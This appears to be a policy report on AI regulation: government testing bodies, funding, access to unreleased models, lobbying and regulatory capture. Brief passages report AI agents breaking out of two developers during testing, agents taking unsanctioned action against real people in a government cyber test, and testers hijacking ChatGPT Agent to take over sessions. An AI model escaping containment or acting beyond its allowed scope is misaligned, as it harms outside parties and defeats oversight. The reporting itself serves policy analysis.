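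A legal requirement can even help create the tests needed to meet it. Controlled drug trials were still fairly new in 1962, and the FDA didn't spell out in detail what made one adequate until 1970. Companies had to improve their trials to sell new drugs. A similar rule might give AI developers a stronger reason to work out how to test their models.

Rules about release would still miss dangers that arise before it. The agents that broke out of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 did so during testing, so a requirement to prove safety before sale would not have stopped them. The 1962 law dealt with a similar gap by regulating experiments on patients as well as sales. But the FDA could more easily see who was receiving experimental drugs than an AI regulator could see what a company is training on its own computers. Koonin argues that AI development is less feasible to regulate than AI use, contrary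 to what people assume, and names verification as one of the main obstacles.

A regulator would also have to decide what to do if no developer could produce convincing evidence. This problem may not arise for some uses, since a carmaker can compare the accident rate of its self-driving cars with that of human drivers. But the best available tests might leave serious doubt about whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. Holding the developer to the burden of proof would then mean banning the model, perhaps for years. If the government was unwilling to do that and accepted weaker evidence, it would be officially approving a model that nobody had shown to be safe.

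## How far do governments depend on company expertise?

The FDA's handling of thalidomide suggests that to judge how much a regulator depends on companies, we need to know more than how many experts it has. We also need to know how much money and computing power it has, whether it can examine models before release, and whether it can force a company to cooperate.

Governments differ widely in the powers and funding they give their AI bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests advanced models but doesn't regulate them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does similar work with far less money. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

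Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that a September order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The US centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Several of the UK and US entries in this table come from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

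| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than three times as many as the US centre | A small team with strong technical experts | More than 125 in 2025, many working on other matters |
| Money | Almost six times the US centre's funding | About $15 million in 2026 | Part of the Commission's wider budget |
| Testing | More than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025 | US models by agreement, and Chinese models | Gained a promise of access to Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 |
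| Access before release | By invitation | By invitation | Can demand access to models the Act covers, but its reach before release is disputed |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines |
| Publication | Publishes research and some test results | Reportedly told in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments | Must protect trade secrets |

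### People and pay

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models from 2025 to industry, or 91.6 percent, up slightly from nearly 90 percent in 2024. OpenAI produced 19. Universities produced one on their own and five more with companies. The research group Epoch AI chooses which models are notable, so the list doesn't count every AI model.

These figures show who builds advanced models, but an organisation can understand models it didn't build. The UK institute built none of the 87, yet it has found flaws in some of the most advanced models. The figures matter more as a sign of where people gain their expertise. An earlier edition of the Stanford index found that about 71 percent of new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities went into industry in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011. Only around 1 percent usually go into government.

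Governments depend on company expertise partly because AI companies pay more. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs with base salaries of roughly $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. The ordinary US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000. The UK institute has offered its most senior technical staff up to £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance on top of a civil service salary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that Kratsios wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

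Some leading experts accept government pay anyway. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning OpenAI's models, heads AI safety at the US centre. Jade Leung, who argued in a 2018 talk that companies should lead on AI governance, is now the UK institute's chief technology officer and advises the prime minister on AI. Both bodies have therefore gained real expertise, though much of it came from people who had worked at AI companies.

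A government can also lose experts for reasons other than pay. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took over the US centre. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In an August letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited press reports that the White House had also ousted Burns's successor, and complained that the centre had no permanent director (Khanna, 2026).

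### Money and computing power

Congress gave the US centre $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's figure of $15 million also counts half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all the AI readiness tasks in the administration's AI plan.

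Politicians from both parties want to spend more on the centre. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked to increase the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, while proposing to cut NIST's regular funding by more than a quarter. None of these proposals would require companies to give the centre access to a model.

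The UK has spent more. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced in October 2026 an additional £120 million for its institute. The same package included £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but they could be worth twice as much as the government's contribution to the laboratory.

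No public tester has anything close to the companies' computing power. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,448 roughly comparable chips, or about one for every 3,100 in the world. At 3.3-fold a year, the world's capacity grows about elevenfold in two years. The US centre's basic funding stayed flat over a two-year period, though each dollar bought more computing as prices fell.

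This gap matters less for testing than for training, because a tester doesn't have to build the model. But testing can still be expensive for a small agency. METR's investigation into the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 of computing. At that price, the US centre's whole $10 million appropriation would cover 25 investigations a year and leave nothing for salaries.

### Access to unreleased models

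Even a well-funded public body can't test a model that the developer keeps to itself. The UK institute, AISI, has early access because companies choose to give it. AISI says that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous and grounded in real risks. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a British minister told Parliament that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". If a developer lost that respect or found the testing inconvenient, the institute couldn't require it to provide access.

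The US centre also relies on voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

The June executive order that asks companies for up to 30 days of access to models before release doesn't change this. It sets up a process led by the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, but explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or approval. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry.

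The US government had no general right to inspect a model before release, but it could stop people from using one, for example through the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. The directive barred only foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the company disabled both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy.

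Public bodies depend much less on companies when testing models whose weights anyone can download. They can run these models on their own computers, remove the safeguards and repeat a test as often as they like, without asking anyone. But no government can recall every copy of published weights, so if the tests reveal a danger, governments can prepare for it but can no longer prevent the release.

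Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details such as the size of some of their largest models. Outside researchers can still use a model's performance and the hardware it was trained on to estimate how much computing power its training took. These estimates help a regulator decide which models a computing-power threshold covers, but not whether a particular model is dangerous.

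### The EU's powers since August 2026

The European Commission can compel much of what the UK and US bodies have to request. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to take these steps against providers of general-purpose models, through the AI Office:

1. It can demand documents and other information about a model.
2. If the information isn't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's programming interface or to its source code.
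3. It can ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market.
4. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing to cooperate.

The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 15 percent of turnover, for one with €100 million. Fines are therefore a serious threat to companies of any size, although the largest could decide that paying one is cheaper than withdrawing a successful model.

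These powers have gaps. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There is also still doubt over the Act's research exemption, which the Commission will have to resolve if it investigates OpenAI and Anthropic, as it reportedly plans to.

The office may also struggle to use everything it obtains. Only some of its more than 125 staff in 2025 were technical specialists. Others were lawyers, economists and people who promote AI innovation. That year the Commission offered about €9 million over three years for outside help in testing for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but contractors face the same shortage of experts.

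The US centre also relies on outsiders to design some tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported that Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, had published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. Meta, which builds its own large models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Meta's stake doesn't make DualChem a bad test, but the government needs someone who can judge the test's quality.

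### The order to stop publishing

A public tester's findings are of little use to legislators or customers if they stay secret. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026).

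Members of both parties took the report seriously. In a letter of 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd urged Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna wrote to the administration in August, asking it to justify the ban. Both letters relied on press reports, so they aren't independent evidence that officials gave the order.

The centre's own publications show that any ban was either incomplete or temporary. NIST (2026) records that the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. The centre then published a joint study with the UK institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. NIST's publication list also includes work on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and new guidance on running evaluations.

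These later assessments cover only Chinese models. That fits the centre's official mandate, which includes assessing adversaries' AI and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, but it would also fit an order that applied mainly to American models. The centre may not have published all its work even on Chinese models, since Khanna accused it of refusing to publish findings on how these models manipulate content.

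Transformer's sources say that the centre still tests frontier models. If it doesn't publish the results, the government may learn a great deal while everyone else relies on what the developers choose to disclose. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finalised the framework for the executive order's separate testing process in August but didn't release it to the public. A company could then advertise that its model had completed the government's review, and customers would have no way to know what the review had tested.

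The secrecy also makes the US government's expertise hard to measure. The National Security Agency has many computer security specialists who don't appear in the budget or staff figures of the government's small civilian testing centre. The US government as a whole may therefore depend on companies less than the centre does.

### Expertise without access

Government testers have found flaws that developers missed. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that the US centre found. In 2025, though, the US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Other protections seemed to make the flaws harmless, but by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, the testers could take over the session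 about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

These cases show that a skilled outsider can sometimes learn things about a model that its developer doesn't know. This is evidence against the claim that only a company's own engineers can acquire the knowledge that matters. But in each case, the developer had given the testers access.

AI companies decide who tests their systems for safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This overlooks the public institutes that also run tests, although a company chooses whether to invite the UK institute too.

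Suppose companies develop 10 dangerous models in a year, and an expert institute would catch 8 of them if it could test them all. If the companies let it test only 5, it will catch about 4. A less skilled regulator that catches half of the dangerous models it tests will catch 5 if it has the legal power to test all 10. The expert institute will do even worse if companies don't let it test the models that worry them most.

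An institute that depends on invitations may also hesitate to embarrass the companies that invite it. The vulnerabilities in the published documentation suggest that the UK institute does report unwelcome findings, but not what would happen if it wanted to delay an important release. A company that refused to let the institute test a model might look suspicious, but only if the public learned of the refusal.

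Expertise also doesn't guarantee influence inside government. The US centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the White House forced it offline, but the centre's findings seem to have made little difference. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The UK institute has closer links to decision-makers, and Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

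Government testers also face some of the same dangers as the companies. AISI disclosed that during a routine cybersecurity test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. A government that wants to run its own tests needs staff who can contain a model as well as staff who can interpret the results.

### Where the dependence lies

Governments depend on companies most for computing power and access to models before release. A company could end the UK institute's early access to its models whenever it chose, however good the institute's staff are. The EU has gone furthest towards ending this kind of dependence, but its legal powers are only a few months old, and it is uncertain how far they apply before a model is released.

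Dependence on company expertise is much easier to reduce. The UK did it within a few years, for less than $100 million a year if Transformer's comparison is right. The United States has more AI companies and far more money, so its civilian testing centre is small mainly because of choices by Congress and successive administrations.

The UK's experience is also some evidence against the last step of the loop, in which company rules reduce the demand for public capacity. While frontier developers operated largely under voluntary commitments, the government increased funding for British testers, and the testers became more capable. The US centre fits the loop better, because it had three years of flat funding and little influence. But the White House sidelined it after a political fight over Anthropic's models, and there is no sign that officials did so because they thought the companies' own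 rules were sufficient.

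## Does relying on company information change the rules?

A government can get most of its information from companies and still write rules they dislike. Nobody can observe what rules it would have written with better information, so the available evidence is signs of influence in public comments, drafts and meetings.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding standard for this evidence in a 2013 chapter on detecting capture. Anyone alleging capture has to show that the industry tried to influence the rule, that its efforts changed the outcome, and that the change harmed the public interest. Showing that a rule suits the industry isn't enough to meet this standard.

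Suppose a company asks the government to limit safety reviews to 30 days, and the government does so. If officials had already chosen 30 days because their tests take three weeks, the company's request didn't change the rule. If they wanted 90 days but accepted 30 because the company asked, the request changed the rule, but this is capture only if the extra 60 days would have been worth the delay.

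Carpenter and his co-editor David Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the rule. Under weak capture, industry influence has made the rule worse, but the rule still does more good than harm.

### Evidence in public comments

Most US agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, which makes these comments the easiest place to look for influence.

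*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evidence different groups supply when agencies ask about AI. The study covered 40 dockets (the public files on proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 federal agencies. Each docket had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The agencies had received 13,698 comments. Removing attachments shorter than two pages, near-identical comments from mass campaigns, and supplementary material left 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other group.

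The team used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations, depending on their format, and about four in five of the items it extracted were correct. The team then sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites. They used fixed rules for most sources and a second model, which searched the web, to identify many of the rest. People classified the sources for which the second model's confidence was low.

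Longer comments cite more sources, so the team compared the groups at equal comment length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that comment repeatedly. The last column of this table applies their ratios to a business comment of typical length, which cites about four sources.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations at typical length |
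|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The gap was widest for research articles. For documents of equal length, universities cited about eight times as many as businesses did, and civil society organisations cited more than three times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites.

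Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, as an earlier study had found in public health. They found no reliable difference between the groups. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 from civil society and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This counts against a simple version of Wagner's theory, in which companies bury an agency in technical references. But the study counts only evidence that comes with a citation. If a company described its own unpublished test results without citing a source, the study would not count them, even though regulators can't get that kind of information elsewhere.

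The study also counts trade associations separately from individual businesses, though they often represent the same companies. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave arguments that cite sources to their associations. Many of the dockets never led to a regulation, so the study can't show whether citations persuaded anyone.

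An older study, published in 2006 by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, did look at outcomes. It compared more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to move their final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted. None of the rules concerned AI, and the pattern could partly reflect businesses asking for changes that were easier to make. Still, the study comes closer to meeting Carpenter's second requirement than anything yet published on AI comments.

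Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 suggests that when an agency cites a comment, it doesn't necessarily mean the comment influenced the rule. About two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

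The three findings are compatible, since businesses could cite less than universities, see agencies reject many of their requests, and still win more often than anyone else. If so, their success would have to come from something other than documented research, such as private data, the threat of a lawsuit, or conversations not recorded in the docket.

### Who changed the American review order

Executive Order 14409, the most important recent US policy on frontier models, had no docket. President Trump signed the order, which deals with reviewing these models before release, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers", so the companies' involvement was official policy from the start.

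That involvement began at least five weeks earlier. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans in late April. On 19 May, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy, briefed a wider group. The Information reported that this group included OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI developer Reflection AI, as well as cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks.

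Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each called Trump to raise concerns. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary reviews would work like a licensing system, slow releases, and become compulsory under a later president.

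The order changed in the 12 days after the leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other "trusted partners", and the signed order allows up to 30. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials whom agencies must consult. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the two texts nearly identical. The draft already stated that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing.

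The shorter review is the clearest case of a changed outcome in the two episodes examined here. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Those officials therefore got most of what they wanted. BGR calls the result a minor win for the industry and Sacks.

But company expertise doesn't seem to have decided the outcome. The reported objections were about competition with China and the fear of future regulation, which officials could assess without a lab's technical knowledge. Kahn also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most technical knowledge, had indicated support for voluntary vetting. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to the lack of any reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier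 AI. That explanation fits better with the president listening to the last few people who called him than with experts misleading the government.

It is also unclear whether the shorter review harmed the public. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the order was worth its drawbacks, but they acknowledge that a 90-day review would put a participating developer behind its competitors. They also note that companies recently released six models in three months, which could have overwhelmed the government's testers.

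Suppose six models arrive every 90 days and the same team reviews them all. If each review lasts 90 days, the team has about six models at a time and can spend a sixth of its time on each. If each review lasts 30 days, the team has about two at a time and can spend half its time on each. Either way, each model gets the equivalent of 15 days of the whole team's work.

Shortening the review makes little difference if the government is short of staff. It matters much more if some tests take a long time, for example because the developer must repair one flaw before testers can look for the next. To show that the shorter review does harm, a critic would have to show which tests the government can no longer finish. Even then, the change would probably be weak capture, since a 30-day review may still be better than none.

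Some of what the companies obtained may not appear in the order. *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, on the conservative media site NewsBusters, quotes a post in which Sacks wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed the order would cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not small updates to existing ones. The signed text contains no such limit and leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. If officials follow the understanding Sacks described, comparing the published drafts would miss an important concession.

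### The edits nobody has published

The framework went through a second round of private drafting. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the 1 August deadline. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that the companies reportedly submitted their edits jointly.

Semafor's report on 4 August seems to contradict this, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details" of the framework before a meeting that day. Both accounts could be true if the three companies had seen an earlier draft but not the final text. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) again reported that officials had shared a draft and that industry had sent back "red lines", or marked-up changes. At the August meeting, officials showed companies the final version but didn't let them scan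 or photograph it.

Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, described some of the framework's contents. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It requires secure storage and detailed access logs while the government has a model. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release.

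Several of these terms suit companies, but it is hard to tell whether any of them came from the companies' edits. Secure storage protects trade secrets, but the June order had already called for confidentiality and intellectual property protection. Vague definitions might help a developer avoid review, but they also let officials pressure any developer they choose. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually worries about too much regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating "de facto licensing" behind closed doors.

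The exemption for open models shows that the final text can mislead. Nvidia develops open models, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the meeting. Nvidia staff also took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The draft may already have contained the exemption, however, so an observer who credits Huang with it could be wrong. The three companies known to have edited that draft mainly sell access to closed models, so they had little obvious reason to ask for an exemption that favours their competitors. Mitchell also reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

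Axios found that the final version has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. If the earlier draft had one and the companies crossed it out, that would be strong evidence that they changed the outcome at the public's expense. But we can't infer anything about the edits from its absence if no draft ever had one.

The government has disclosed one way it relies directly on company information. Under the order, developers and officials together choose the trusted partners that get early access to a model. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had this access by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. In a later lawsuit, the government said it draws the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes.

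A hospital or small bank that isn't already a customer may therefore struggle to get early access to a model that could help it find security flaws. Relying on company information could have this effect even if nobody intended it. However, officials may add or remove names, and existing customers may be the organisations best able to use the model quickly. Researchers would have to compare the lists with the final selections to see how much independent judgement officials exercised.

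### The European code of practice

The EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI much more openly. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the AI Office that they comply with the AI Act in some other way.

The Commission published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. By its account, 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The companies therefore didn't write the code themselves, but they did have extra access to the experts. The Commission invited model developers to separate workshops on the grounds that they were the ones who would have to follow the code.

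Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that this access had weakened the code. They complained that civil society groups mostly had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where participants voted for the questions they wanted answered.

They can point to a specific change between the drafts. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider and kept four compulsory ones: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the change rewrote what legislators had agreed.

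A respectable legal argument supports the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination arguably doesn't qualify because much simpler models can also discriminate. But the Act's introductory text supports the critics, since it mentions harmful bias and discrimination when discussing systemic risks. The final code partly accommodates the critics by requiring developers to look for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, although they don't automatically have to treat discrimination as one.

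Other provisions survived industry opposition. Large developers objected to compulsory outside testing, but the final code still requires independent external evaluation of the most advanced models. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions could become large loopholes, particularly while qualified evaluators are scarce. Even so, if the drafters had simply done what companies wanted, they would probably have made outside testing optional.

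The companies also disagreed about the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed despite complaining about how the code treated copyright and trade secrets, and groups representing authors and other rights holders complained that the code did too little for them. One side may have lost much more than the other, so complaints from both don't prove that the code is balanced.

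By Carpenter's standard, the European evidence is better than the American evidence on the framework but still incomplete. It shows that companies tried to influence the code and that the text moved in a direction many of them favoured, but not that the workshops caused the move. In the same months, the Commission was making competitiveness a priority and the US government was criticising European technology rules. The experts may also have decided for themselves that a shorter list of risks would be easier to apply.

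### Whether money explains more than expertise

Companies may owe their influence to money instead of knowledge. If so, hiring more government engineers would do little to reduce it.

AI companies spend enough on lobbying to make this plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023.

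Election spending is larger still. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes what it sees as excessive AI regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. That is about 20 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying that year. The group's main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026, Meta had reportedly put $65 million into committees for state elections, and Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

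Experiments and natural comparisons suggest that money and connections help people get access to officials. In a study published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. They randomly varied whether each office learned that the attendees were donors. Offices that learned this made senior officials available three to four times as often as offices that did not.

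Connections can matter more than knowledge of a subject. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists presumably still knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

The May episode fits this explanation only in part. Musk had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and his side got the signing postponed. But OpenAI had indicated support for the order, and Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee supporting Trump. Trump also signed the order within two weeks, with a shorter but otherwise almost unchanged review, so the donors who opposed it didn't get everything they wanted.

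Money and expertise are hard to separate because companies use money to buy expertise. A large lobbying budget pays for engineers who can explain a test to an official and lawyers who can draft an amendment overnight. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying mostly works as a subsidy, giving legislators the research and labour they need to pursue goals they already share with the lobbyists.

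The explanations make different predictions. If expertise matters most, companies should succeed most on technical details that officials can't check, such as how to decide whether a model has dangerous cyber capabilities, and the best-informed companies should do better than the biggest donors. If money or personal access matters most, companies should win just as easily on questions that anyone can understand, such as the length of the review. The technical threshold would better test the influence of expertise, but it is classified.

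### Records that could answer the question

A researcher trying to settle the matter would need more than the final text. The useful records would be:

- every dated draft, including one from before officials first briefed the companies
- the changes that each company and outside group requested
- attendance lists and minutes for the meetings where they discussed those changes
- officials' reasons for accepting or rejecting each request
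- any tests or advice from independent experts on the same points

The earliest draft matters because officials may give companies what they want before anyone asks. The May draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing. That could equally have been the companies' idea, the administration's own preference, or an attempt to head off objections. A comparison that began in May would miss all three possibilities.

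Requests from outside groups also matter, because the share of company requests that officials accept can overstate industry influence. Suppose companies asked for 40 changes to the framework and officials accepted 24, or 60 percent. If independent security experts had separately recommended 16 of those 24, only 8 would rest on the companies' word alone. A researcher could then focus on how each of those 8 affected the public.

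A high success rate for companies could also mean that they only asked for what they expected to get. Officials' written reasons would help show whether companies influenced the decisions. If officials wrote that they accepted a company's claim that a test was impossible, and government testers later carried it out, the record would show that the company had influenced them and that its claim was wrong.

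Governments can make this possible without publishing military secrets. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark for testing models, but none to hide how the programme works. De Mooy points out that the US has long published technical thresholds for its export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

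The Trump administration has so far refused to release information on its AI testing framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The government reached an agreement with the group that month but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

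Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records it is withholding, which total only 60 pages. Two are the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. The other 28 are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners. The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of its internal discussions.

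If Protect Democracy wins, the records released would show what the framework requires, but probably not who shaped it. In September, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, partners and legal authority, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for information on security flaws. The narrower request doesn't cover the earlier draft or the edits from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

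## Do company rules hold without public enforcement?

A company has to obey a public rule, even one it helped to write, but nobody can make it obey a rule of its own. Voluntary rules therefore protect the public only if companies keep them when doing so takes money or time.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Brockman signed for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Musk for xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump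 AI accord*).

The text is under 400 words long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
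2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Each company hires its outside auditor, who reports to the company's board. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they didn't promise to show either group the auditors' findings. The board committee may also be less independent in practice at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who review its safety.

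AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) found no stated way to hold a company liable for breaking the commitment, and Trump called the accord "morally binding".

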